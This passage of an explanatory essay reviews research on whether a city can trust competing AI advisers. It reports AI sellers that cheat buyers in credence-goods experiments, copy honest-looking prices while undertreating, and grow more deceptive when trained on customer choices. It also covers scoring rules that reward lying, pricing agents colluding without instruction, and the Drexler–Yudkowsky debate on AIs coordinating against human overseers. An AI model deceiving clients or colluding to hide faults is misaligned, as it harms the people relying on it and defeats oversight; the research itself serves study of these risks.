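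An informed expert expects at least 0.05 whatever the rival says, and so accepts the contract. An ignorant expert might think the true chance could be either 0.2 or 0.8. The safest forecast is then 0.5, but it loses 0.13 on average if the rival knows the true chance. Barreras and Riascos assume that ignorant experts judge a contract by the worst that could happen, so this expert refuses. The contract costs the city little, because any reward for forecasting better than the rival comes from the rival, and the two experts together receive only 0.10 per event.

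The contract can work even if the city will see only one outcome, because it sorts the experts when they decide whether to sign. The outcome itself is weak evidence of who was right, since an expert who correctly gives a probability of 0.8 against a rival's 0.5 will still have to pay 0.73 one time in five.

But two ignorant experts who give the same forecast always collect 0.05 each, however bad the forecast is. The contract therefore relies on each expert being unsure what the other knows and will say, and two copies of one AI model would have little doubt about either. It also relies on ignorant experts being extremely cautious. An ignorant AI that cared about its average earnings and thought its rival was probably ignorant too might well sign the contract.

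*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) instead treats an expert as someone who knows how to find things out. The paper confirms that if an expert can't learn anything new, any contract that every expert would accept will also attract charlatans. If the expert can learn, a simple contract does better. The adviser receives a fee, names the outcome it thinks least likely, and pays a penalty if that outcome occurs.

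One of their examples can be adapted to the estuary. Suppose the ground is either firm or soft, and the probability that it sinks by more than 10 centimetres in the first winter is 1/4 if it is firm and 3/4 if it is soft. A test boring correctly shows which it is 3/4 of the time, but only an expert can interpret it. An expert who is undecided before using the boring will pay the penalty 3/8 of the time, and an undecided charlatan half the time. With a fee of 35 and a penalty of 80, the expert expects to make 5 before paying for the boring, and the charlatan expects to lose 5.

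A charlatan who is confident for no good reason will still accept the contract. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract experts will accept can deter every charlatan, whatever the charlatan believes. Screening advisers by contract still suits AI advisers, whose main advantage may be that they can run and interpret far more tests than a human. The city only has to choose an outcome that it will see soon.

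### Advisers who know the truth and hide it

The tests and contracts above are meant to catch advisers who are ignorant, and the theorems assume that a true expert reports what it knows. An informed adviser that lies only about the great storm will pass every test that an honest expert would pass.

A proper scoring rule penalises lying, but only once the outcome is known. Suppose an adviser believes that the embankments have a 30 per cent chance of failing within sixty years and tells the city 5 per cent. This lowers its expected Brier score by 2 × 0.25², or 0.125. If the city pays 1,000 for each point, the lie costs the adviser an expected 125 in sixty years' time. To a developer that values money a year from now at nine-tenths of money today, that loss is worth about 0.2 now, and the firm that builds embankments could easily offer more than that for the lie.

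Comparing advisers can give them a reason to lie. *Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage* (Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez, 2023) models two experts who each want to look better informed than the other. Each expert is either wise, and always knows the right answer, or normal, and has only a good hint. The principal they advise thinks one of them is more likely to be wise, and may never learn the right answer.

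Suppose the council thinks the stronger adviser has a 90 per cent chance of being wise and the weaker one 20 per cent, and that a normal adviser's hint is right 70 per cent of the time. The council assumes that both advisers say what they believe, and it doesn't learn who is right. Its estimates rise to 92 and 26 per cent if the advisers agree, and fall to 85 and 2 per cent if they disagree. Disagreement therefore leaves the stronger adviser 82 points ahead, compared with 66 after agreement. If the stronger adviser expects the weaker one to give the right answer, it may prefer to give the wrong one.

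Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez model two experts who care about reputation but not about what the principal decides. They show that when the experts differ enough in reputation and the principal learns the truth rarely enough, complete honesty is never an equilibrium if each expert also cares about the other's reputation. Under the same conditions, it is always an equilibrium if each cares only about its own. A market that ranks AI advisers on questions with little feedback could therefore produce false disagreements between AIs that have no stake in the flood defence.

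### What AI forecasters have shown

AIs now have track records, and over short periods these are very good. Metaculus, a website where people and programs forecast public events, regularly compares AI bots with professional forecasters. Its spring 2026 tournament used 297 questions with answers due between January and May, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals also answered 99 of them. Metaculus combined the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and did the same for the ten best bots. The bot team finished 1.25 points per question behind, a gap small enough to be chance. A year earlier, the gap had been about 20 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that it had fallen to 0.26 points by the summer, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

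These tournaments also provide some evidence that track records help identify accurate forecasters. In the spring, Metaculus chose the ten bots by their results on questions the professionals did not answer, and those bots also did well on the questions both groups answered. Much larger teams, which included bots with worse records, were clearly less accurate. In the summer, according to Wilson, a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind the professionals. A customer who picks AI forecasters by their past scores will do much better than one who picks at random, at least when the new questions resemble the old ones.

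Other contests had similar results. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, with other AIs in second and fifth place. The questions in that contest cover about four months. Metaculus and the blog Astral Codex Ten also run a longer contest, with questions that resolve within the year. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419*, the best bot in the 2025 contest came ninth out of 2,975 entrants.

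ForecastBench continually compares AI systems' forecasts with those of "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) rates several systems level with them. A system appears on the main ranking 50 days after it submits its forecasts. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to adjust for later changes in the questions.

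An adviser can also build a good record partly by copying market prices. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, points out in *Not So Fast* that when GPT-4.5 could see prediction-market prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared the ForecastBench entrants with the market prices they had received. Of those with enough results to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after allowing for the number of entrants. An adviser that copies good prices will look like an expert on any question that has a busy market, but it won't have a price to copy when the city asks about its own embankments sixty years ahead.

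### From short forecasts to long ones

Forecasting skill seems to carry over to somewhat longer periods. Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. A council could reasonably take a good record over four months as evidence of some skill over a year, but a sixty-year forecast is much further from anything in the record.

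People already ask AIs questions whose answers may be impossible to check. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a forecasting AI gave a 7 per cent chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040, partly because the country doesn't routinely count colds and a halving would be hard to demonstrate. So even in 2040 people may be unable to score the forecast.

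Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) explains that researchers mostly study short forecasts because they don't want to wait fifty years for a result. The ideal experiment would be to remove everything an AI knows about recent times and ask it to forecast them. For example, an AI trained only on documents from before 1960 could forecast which dykes would fail by 2020, and the city could check the answers immediately. This would be good evidence about whether AIs can learn to forecast that far ahead, but weaker evidence about a newer adviser's honesty, since that adviser knows that nobody will check its sixty-year forecast for sixty years.

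### The scheme that nobody builds

Even if the city waits, it will see the outcome of only one of the two schemes. If it builds the barrier, it can score the advisers' forecasts about the barrier but not those about the embankments. Prediction markets have the same problem with questions of the form "if we do this, what will happen?", and have to refund the bets when the condition isn't met.

When forecasts also decide which scheme the city builds, a proper scoring rule can reward lying. Suppose the city asks an adviser how likely each scheme is to finish on budget, then builds the one with the higher forecast. It pays the adviser 1 minus the forecast's squared error, a form of the Brier score, so a perfect forecast earns 1. The adviser thinks the barrier has a 60 per cent chance of finishing on budget and the embankments 10 per cent.

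If the adviser forecasts honestly, the city builds the barrier, and the adviser expects to earn only 0.52 because it is quite unsure how the barrier will turn out. If it instead gives the barrier a 5 per cent chance, the city builds the embankments and scores the adviser's honest forecast of 10 per cent for them, which earns 0.82 on average. Nobody tests the false forecast, because the city never builds the barrier. The adviser has no interest in either scheme, but it earns more and improves its track record by steering the city to the worse one. This is known as the decision-market problem.

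The city can fix this by choosing the scheme by lottery, giving every scheme some chance, and dividing the adviser's pay by the chosen scheme's chance of winning. For example, if the embankments have a 5 per cent chance and win, the city multiplies the pay for that forecast by 20. On average, the adviser then earns as much as if the city had built both schemes and scored both forecasts, so it does best by being honest about each. But one time in twenty the city has to build the scheme it thinks is worse. That may be acceptable for a short trial section of embankment, but hardly for the whole defence.

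The council could instead compare cities that chose barriers with cities that chose embankments. But cities probably build barriers where the storms are worst, so barriers might fail more often even if they are the better defence. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes the same problem with elections. A party may be more likely to win when the economy is already bad, so a forecast that the economy will be bad if the party wins doesn't show that voting for it does harm.

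AIs may get better at separating the effect of a choice from the conditions surrounding it. They could, for example, forecast every combination of the relevant conditions, then compare cases that differ only in the choice. Ten conditions that can each go two ways give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but feasible for an AI. About a year before the post, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AIs were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Experts that Astral Codex Ten spoke to expected AIs to improve gradually at conditional questions, but thought they were still worse than top superforecasters.

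The institute is now testing AIs on Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on to see what would have happened. The city could similarly test both schemes against the same storm in a scale model of the estuary. The result would be only as reliable as the model, so the council would need a way to judge the model without relying on the two advisers.

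## Does competition reward honesty when buyers cannot judge quality?

In a laboratory market, the experimenter knows the right answer and can count how often sellers cheat. Dulleck and colleagues ran the first large experiment of this kind on credence goods, with 936 students as buyers and sellers.

### A market for repairs

Each buyer in the experiment has a problem that is equally likely to be big or small, and doesn't know which. The seller finds out at no cost, then carries out either a full repair, which costs the seller 6 and fixes any problem, or a cheap one, which costs 2 and fixes only small problems. A solved problem is worth 10 to the buyer. Sellers post a price for each repair, and buyers see the prices before deciding whether to trade. Anyone who stays out of the market gets 1.6.

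The most common prices were 6 for the cheap repair and 8 for the full one. If a buyer with a big problem accepts these prices, an honest seller does the full repair and earns 2. A dishonest seller does the cheap repair, bills for the full one and earns 6, while the buyer loses 8 instead of gaining 2. If the problem is small, the seller can do the cheap repair and charge 8, and the buyer will never know the price should have been 6.

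Groups of four buyers and four sellers played for 16 rounds. After each round, buyers learned what they had earned, and so whether the repair had worked. Dulleck and colleagues varied four features of the market:

- Under liability, sellers had to solve the buyer's problem.
- Under verifiability, buyers could see which repair they got, and sellers had to charge the price for that repair.
- With reputation, buyers could recognise sellers they had met before, but could not see how those sellers had treated anyone else.
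- With competition, buyers chose among all four sellers instead of getting one at random.

### What each rule changed

The table shows nine of the 16 versions. Undertreatment is the share of buyers with big problems who got the cheap repair. Efficiency is the share of the possible gain from trade that the market achieved, with gains measured against what people would have had by staying out.

| Rule | Market | Buyers who traded | Undertreatment | Average price | Efficiency |
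|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random seller | 45% | 53% | 7.08 | 18% |
| None | Reputation | 63% | 56% | 7.14 | 27% |
| None | Competition | 73% | 73% | 5.35 | 13% |
| None | Both | 85% | 64% | 5.80 | 14% |
| Verifiability | Random seller | 50% | 60% | 6.44 | 16% |
| Verifiability | Competition | 88% | 53% | 5.19 | 34% |
| Verifiability | Both | 93% | 36% | 5.58 | 46% |
| Liability | Random seller | 82% | none | 7.77 | 84% |
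| Liability | Competition | 99% | none | 5.42 | 92% |

Liability had by far the largest effect. Liable sellers still overcharged 75 per cent of the time when they could, but overcharging only moves money from buyer to seller. Overtreatment was rare, at 2 to 6 per cent in the markets with random sellers.

Without liability or verifiability, competition cut prices by about a quarter and attracted more buyers, but it did not make the market more efficient. Undertreatment rose from 53 to 73 per cent, though the rise could be chance. Competition may have failed to help because cheats can charge less than honest sellers. An honest seller spends 4 per repair on average, while one who always does the cheap repair spends 2. Buyers could see prices before paying, and about two-thirds of those who traded in these markets went to a seller with the lowest price for a full repair.

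Reputation alone also had disappointing results. It reduced overcharging from 88 to 62 per cent, but sellers undertreated just as often. More buyers took the risk of trading, and they earned an average of 0.75 per round, less than half of what they would have had by staying out. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that reputation can make customers too trusting. Buyers also had little evidence about each seller, because they met a given seller only about four times in the game, and in half of those meetings the problem would be small enough for any repair to fix.

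In theory, verifiability should work as well as liability. A seller who charges 6 for the cheap repair and 10 for the full one earns 4 either way and has no reason to choose the wrong one, so buyers should look for prices like these. But only about 4 per cent of the prices followed this pattern. Many sellers charged 6 and 8, which earned them twice as much on the cheap repair as on the full one.

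Verifiability did help once buyers could also remember sellers and choose among them. Undertreatment then fell from 60 to 36 per cent, and efficiency nearly tripled. This is the experiment's best evidence in favour of competition. But these buyers also found out every round whether their problem was solved, and the city on the estuary would not have that feedback.

Some sellers were honest even when cheating paid. With no rules, no reputation and no competition, 27 per cent of them gave every buyer the right repair in all 16 rounds. But the market did little to help buyers find honest sellers.

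### Liability depends on proof

The game enforced liability perfectly by preventing liable sellers from choosing an inadequate repair. In real markets, someone has to establish afterwards that the repair failed. Dulleck and colleagues point out that patients may know they are still in pain but be unable to prove it in court. The result may also depend on what the buyer did, such as whether a patient followed the doctor's instructions.

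Liability deters cheating only if the damages, multiplied by the chance that a court can establish the failure, exceed what the seller gains by cheating. Undertreating saves the seller 4. If the damages equal the buyer's loss of 10, the court must be able to establish the failure more than 40 per cent of the time. If it can do so only one time in ten, the damages must exceed 40.

The city could make its adviser pay whenever the flood defence fails, whatever the adviser believed at the time. The advantage over punishing lies is that a court would not have to judge the adviser's honesty. It would still have to decide whether the defence should have withstood the storm, and whether the city had maintained the embankments properly. The adviser would also pay nothing for bad advice if the storm never came, because the defence would not have failed.

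This kind of liability also does nothing to stop a city from buying more protection than it needs, and may encourage it to. Dulleck and colleagues note that when sellers can't be sure of their diagnosis, the threat of a lawsuit gives them a reason to overtreat. In their experiment, the diagnosis was always right and the seller paid for a better repair. On the estuary, the city pays for the barrier, so an adviser that would be ruined by a flood has a strong reason to recommend the biggest one.

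### AI buyers and sellers

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) repeated the experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. Each market had four competing sellers and lasted one round. When AIs played both sides, no buyer traded in 320 simulated markets without liability, while every buyer traded in the 160 markets with liability.

The AI buyers had good reason to stay away, because AI sellers usually planned to cheat when their instructions gave them no objective, and always did when told to maximise their own earnings. In the markets without rules, sellers told to care about fairness or about the joint earnings of buyer and seller were mostly honest. But buyers couldn't see those instructions, so they avoided the honest sellers too.

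People did better when they traded with one another. With no rules, 66 per cent of human buyers traded with human sellers, and only 15 to 20 per cent of those sellers chose to overcharge. When the sellers were AIs told to maximise their earnings, 44 to 50 per cent of human buyers traded, and the market produced about 38 per cent of its potential income, compared with 61 per cent when the sellers were human. Under a liability rule, AI and human sellers attracted the same share of buyers, and the markets were equally efficient.

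Erlei also showed some of the AI sellers 300 records of human buyers' choices and the prices they had seen. Under verifiability, these AIs set prices of 4 and 8, which earn the seller the same profit on either repair and so suggest honesty. As many people traded with them as with human sellers. The AIs then did the cheap repair every time, even though the full repair would have earned them just as much. Because they copied honest people's prices without acting honestly, buyers could no longer use those prices as a fairly reliable sign of good faith.

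In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) used a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and had four sellers and four buyers play for 16 rounds. At first, buyers often refused to trade with sellers who had selfish instructions or none. Prices then fell and most buyers started trading, but sellers kept cheating. The table shows undertreatment in competitive markets with no rules, alongside the human figures.

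| Sellers | Without reputation | With reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 73% | 64% |
| AIs with no stated objective | 99.8% | 87% |
| AIs told to maximise their own earnings | 100% | 100% |
| AIs told to care only about fairness | 2% | 5% |
| AIs told to maximise joint earnings | 6% | 3% |

The sellers' objectives mattered much more than the institutions. Even with verifiability, sellers with selfish instructions or none undertreated close to 100 per cent of the time, because AI buyers looked for low prices and not at which repair earned the seller more. Reputation raised total income where sellers had no stated objective and lowered it where they were selfish. Some of this may be chance, because the selfish sellers undertreated every time with and without reputation, so total income in their markets depended only on how many buyers traded and how many of those buyers had small problems.

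Erlei and Meub tested liability only in one-round markets, where every buyer traded. They left liability out of the longer games because it had already solved the problem, though they note that fraud by real experts is often impossible to prove.

Honest sellers did not earn more than dishonest ones in these markets. Without rules or reputation, sellers with no stated objective earned about 2 per round, those with a fairness objective roughly broke even, and those aiming to maximise joint earnings lost money because they set their prices so low. But all the sellers in each market had the same objective, so the honest ones never competed with the dishonest ones.

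The instructions may also have encouraged ruthless play. They told the models to act as participants in a game and find a strategy, and reminded sellers that they had no legal duty to solve the buyer's problem. An AI with real customers might behave better. The AI sellers still cheated even though Erlei told them that real people would gain or lose money, but they had also been told to earn as much as possible.

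The capability gap in these games is also tiny, since the seller knows only one fact that the buyer doesn't, and the buyer would understand it immediately if told. The games can't show how a far more capable AI would use its advantage, or whether it would want to cheat at all. But competition failed to stop the cheating even though buyers learned the result of every repair, so it would probably do no better where they learn nothing.

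### When buyers can see the objective

Honest and dishonest AIs did compete in another of Erlei's experiments. Human sellers could hand their decisions to Claude and choose its objective, and human buyers then chose among four sellers. When the objectives were hidden and there were no rules, 53 per cent of buyers went to an AI maximising the seller's earnings, probably because it had the lowest prices. When buyers could see the objectives, only 11 per cent did, and the share who went to an AI maximising joint earnings rose from 20 to 58 per cent.

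With neither liability nor verifiability, the market then produced 74 per cent of the income it could have, up from 52 per cent. So competition can reward honesty even if buyers can't judge the work, as long as they can judge what the seller is trying to do. However, sellers don't necessarily want buyers to be able to judge this. When there were no rules, sellers earned most in the version where all the AIs were selfish and buyers didn't know it.

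The buyers could rely on the disclosure because Erlei controlled it and the AI largely followed its instructions. In an ordinary market, as Erlei acknowledges, such disclosures might need regulation to be credible. The city could demand to read its adviser's instructions, but it would also have to know whether training had given the adviser some other goal. A very capable AI's claim that it is trying to help may be as hard to check as anything it says about the storm.

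### Training AIs to win customers

The AIs in these markets got their objectives from written instructions, but developers can also train a model on whatever wins customers. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did this with two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the sales test, a model read a real product description and wrote two pitches. Twenty simulated customers, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, each chose the pitch they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning pitches. They ran similar tests with campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories.

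A 6.3 per cent increase in sales came with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing. In elections, a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation and 12.5 per cent more populist rhetoric. On social media, 7.5 per cent more engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation and 16.3 per cent more encouragement of harmful behaviour. These increases occurred even though the models were instructed to stick to the facts.

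These results are less dramatic than they sound. The 6.3 per cent gain in sales means that the trained model won about 56 per cent of its contests with the untrained one, and the deceptive share of its pitches rose from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent. The two sales figures come from different training runs, and in the run with the 6.3 per cent gain, deception rose by only 5.7 per cent. The election figures combine results from two models. The social media figures come from a single run, in which disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent of posts, but disinformation fell in the other model.

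El and Zou repeated the tests with simulated people defined by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Deceptive marketing and populism increased again, but election disinformation did not increase on average. So training on an audience's choices can make a model less honest, but the effect was often small and depended on the model and the audience.

In one sales pitch, a trained model advertised a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so inventing a detail could win a sale without the risk of losing one. Real people also preferred one trained model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, but they too judged only the pitches. El and Zou expect that real users could penalize some inventions because they have outside knowledge. Anyone who buys the case will also find out what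 it is made of.

The researchers could measure deception because they had the product descriptions and an AI to compare the pitches with them. No such description exists for a claim that goes beyond all human knowledge, so the same training could make a model less honest without the measurements showing it.

### Losing without noticing

A customer with a perfectly loyal agent can also lose out if that agent is less capable than its rivals. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 test of this. Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and then AI agents traded on their behalf for a week without asking them for approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods in person.

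Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market, whose deals did not count. In two of the four markets, it randomly gave each person an agent that was either Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

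The people with the weaker agent, Haiku, did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. They could compare all four sets of results, which an ordinary customer could not.

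Customers like these would have no reason to switch agents. Telling an agent to bargain hard didn't help either, once Anthropic allowed for the higher asking prices of people who gave that instruction. The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading household items, so the results may not carry over to bigger purchases or to markets where companies design agents to exploit one another. But people understand household goods well, and can look up what a used bike is worth. Anthropic could also measure the gap by selling the same bike twice, whereas a city can't buy its flood defence twice to find out whether a better agent would have negotiated a better contract.

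### Advisers who out-persuade experts

Buyers in the repair game saw only prices, but an AI adviser can also talk to its customers, and AIs have become very good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AIs with human persuaders in 18,978 written conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, had time to research them and could win cash prizes. The AIs still moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters on a 100-point scale. In another test, an AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

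The AIs' main advantage seems to be how much they can say. They made about 37 factual claims per conversation, but about 12 when the researchers limited them to human speed and message length. Under those limits, they were no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against an AI. Across the groups of humans and AIs, the number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims explained 75 per cent.

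Listeners could barely tell when a persuader was giving them false information. The share of claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims made people feel they had learned a lot, just as true ones did. If customers choose advisers in the same way, an honest adviser that makes only the claims it can support will lose to one that makes three times as many claims.

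Persuasive AIs don't have to lie, though. In the experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 95.7 per cent of a persuasive chatbot's claims passed an accuracy test, and telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them made it less persuasive. A council that knows an adviser works for a barrier company may therefore be harder to sway. But an adviser can still mislead with true claims by leaving out the ones that don't suit it, as the seller of the soil survey did.

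The AIs' influence also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. This fading matters less for a single vote, since a council that commits to a barrier the day after being persuaded can't easily reverse its decision months later.

These were disputes about British public policy, where researchers could check the claims and the listeners already had opinions. The AIs' advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about an issue, so it might be greater on subjects where nobody knows much. Each listener heard from only one persuader at a time. A rival AI could have pointed out the false claims, but the listener would then have had to decide which AI to believe.

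## Will the AI advisers act and err independently?

A rival AI can expose a false claim only if it hasn't made the same mistake and hasn't agreed to keep quiet. Suppose the city on the estuary hires three advisers, each wrong about one question in ten. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong together 0.1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If their errors always coincide, all three are wrong 10 per cent of the time, as often as a single adviser. If half of each adviser's errors come from a source they all share, such as a faulty set of river records, all three are wrong about 5 per cent of the time, 50 times as often as independent advisers would be.

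Collusion, meaning coordination among supposed rivals against the principal's interest, can look the same from outside as a shared mistake. If three advisers all fail to mention a weakness in the embankments, the council can't tell from what they say whether they agreed to hide it or all missed it. The two problems need different remedies, because a reward may persuade an AI to break an agreement but does much less to help an AI that hasn't noticed the weakness.

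### Can many AIs keep a secret?

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, has long argued that people can use very capable AIs without trusting any of them. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he describes a division of labour in which some AIs compete to write plans and others compete to find faults in them. Humans choose a plan, and further AIs carry it out and monitor the results.

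The advisers won't act independently if they all collude. Drexler thinks collusion is harder when there are many AIs, they differ from one another, and they have opposed goals. It is also harder when they exchange little information, don't deal with one another repeatedly, know little about their situation, and need every one of them to take part. Designers control most of these conditions. For example, they can run a fixed model afresh on each question, so that it can't remember and return earlier favours.

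Adding more AI critics helps only if they decide independently. Suppose each critic has an independent 20 per cent chance of reporting a fault that the others want to hide. The fault stays hidden 64 per cent of the time with two critics and about 1 per cent of the time with twenty. If the twenty are copies of one model and all decide alike, it stays hidden 80 per cent of the time. Drexler accepts that copies may support one another's deceptions, and that designers must sometimes count them as a single source.

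As with the Guardian Angels, the council also has to recognise when a report is true, which is much easier for a report of a budget error than for a forecast about the great storm.

Drexler claims that some arrangements prevent collusion, so an example of one that doesn't wouldn't refute him. But the city has to work with the advisers it can get. In an online discussion of the proposal, critics pointed out that AIs on the internet can communicate in many ways, that language models learn from much the same text, and that one large model may outperform a group of specialised ones. The city has two advisers, and each can read what the other publishes.

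### Paying AIs to report one another

The "Guardian Angels" proposal would reward AIs for reporting one another. Suppose two AIs each gain 10 by hiding a fault together. The city offers 12 to an AI that reports the other and fines the reported AI 20. If both report, both get 0. Reporting is then better for each AI, whatever it expects the other to do, because it gets 12 instead of 10 if the other stays silent and 0 instead of −20 if the other reports.

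This works if each AI makes its own decision and wants something the city can give. The city could probably outbid a contractor's secret commission, but not a plan that would give the AIs control of far more than the city owns.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that sufficiently capable AIs would not make separate decisions, because they could reason about each other's code. In the example, each AI could adopt the rule "stay silent if the other follows this rule, and otherwise report". Neither can then report while the other stays silent, so neither can win the prize of 12. The remaining outcomes are 10 each or nothing, so both stay silent.

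In Yudkowsky's example, one AI designs tiny machines and another checks the designs. The designer secretly wants to make staples, and the checker wants to make paperclips. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its designs through, and the checker can verify this commitment. Humans can't verify it, so they can neither join the deal nor make a credible counteroffer. Yudkowsky expects twenty superintelligent AIs with different goals to cooperate with one another but not with humanity.

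For an alliance to work, the AIs need something to share, goals that are not exact opposites, and reliable knowledge of what each will do, including whether it will keep its promise once humans have lost control. One participant in the discussion with Drexler objected that AIs with different long-term goals would want the same resources and eventually fight over them. That is plausible, but the alliance would only have to last until people could no longer stop it.

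The need for reliable knowledge is harder to meet. People can't yet interpret the billions of numbers that make up present models, and one AI can trust another's promise only as far as it can interpret the other's numbers. *A Common Sense Argument for Mutually Misaligned AGIs* assumes that superintelligent AIs would solve this problem by learning to state their own values formally. If they do, the same skill might also help people. Another participant suggested that AIs that care about humans could prove this to one another and form the stronger alliance.

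AIs may also be able to coordinate without reading code or exchanging messages. *A Common Sense Argument* compares them to three suspects whom the police question separately. Two know each other well, so each can guess what alibi the other will invent. Their stories match, so the third suspect's looks like a lie. Two AIs that learned from the same text might similarly guess which fault the other would leave out. Stopping them from communicating, as Drexler suggests, would not prevent this.

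Drexler and Yudkowsky disagree less about weaker AIs. Yudkowsky said he could believe that fairly weak AIs would fail to cooperate, but doubted that people could use them to prevent stronger AIs from destroying the world a few months later. Drexler thought they could help people design and build defences in time. One reader thought Drexler was right about large, carefully designed groups and Yudkowsky was right about two AIs arguing without constraints. The city's situation is much closer to that of the two AIs.

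Some coordination has already happened at present levels of ability. In an incident in July 2026, supposedly isolated AI agents coordinated with one another.

### Keeping prices high without an agreement

Most experiments on collusion among AIs concern prices, where economists have a precise theory. Suppose *n* sellers can earn 100 a month between them if they all charge a high price. A seller that undercuts the rest takes the whole 100 once, after which prices collapse and nobody makes a profit. If each seller values next month's profit at a fraction *δ* of this month's, keeping the price high is worth (100/*n*)/(1 − *δ*) to each of them. Nobody undercuts as long as

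*δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

Two sellers can keep the price high if *δ* is at least 0.5, while ten sellers need at least 0.9. They can do this without talking, as long as they see one another's prices and expect retaliation for undercutting. Concern for future business makes sellers honest when customers can detect cheating, but here it discourages them from competing on price.

Even simple programs can learn to do this. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews earlier work in which independent learning programs that knew only their own past profits ended up charging more than the competitive price. It also describes a study of German petrol stations, which found that where only two stations competed locally, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

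Language models seem to collude in similar ways. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) builds on experiments by Fish and colleagues, in which language models in a repeated market reached prices above the competitive level, although no one had told them to collude. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models with a memory of past rounds ran firms that could each sell several products. The firms divided the products among themselves, although they could not message one another. Two flood advisers, one favouring barriers and the other embankments, could do something similar if they stopped criticising each other's proposals.

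Differences between the sellers can break up this kind of collusion. A seller whose *δ* is 0.4 will undercut a single rival even if the rival is very patient. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tests such differences in a repeated pricing game between agents running DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model. It varies the agents' patience and whether they can see their rivals' past prices, and finds collusion fragile when the agents differ. *Who Leads and Who Collects* notes that nearly all the research concerns markets with two sellers, and that collusion is harder to sustain with more sellers, as the formula implies. Both points support Drexler's advice to use many different AIs.

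These experiments are only indirect evidence about honesty, because a high price does not make advice false. They do show that AIs can act together against their customers without planning it, messaging each other or being instructed to. A city can notice a high price by comparing it with prices elsewhere, but it has no such comparison for a fault that neither adviser mentions.

### Mistakes the models share

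Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. To find out whether they also make the same mistakes, researchers compare their agreement with what chance would produce. Suppose two models each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right 81 per cent of the time and both wrong 1 per cent, or 82 per cent in total. If the true total is 91 per cent, their similarity is

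(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

A score of 0 means the two models' errors are independent, and a score of 1 means the models always succeed and fail together. If each model is wrong on 10 per cent of questions, both are wrong on 1 per cent of questions at a score of 0 and on 5.5 per cent at a score of 0.5.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each model gives to each possible answer. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, then compared each model with other developers' models in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

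Models also tend to give higher marks to models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without access to the correct ones, and all nine showed this bias even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 per cent of the answers from a smaller model in its own family and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was clearly more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. So an auditor from a different company may still favour an adviser that makes the same mistakes as the auditor.

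*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a larger sample. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed. On another set, which 349 models answered, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies.

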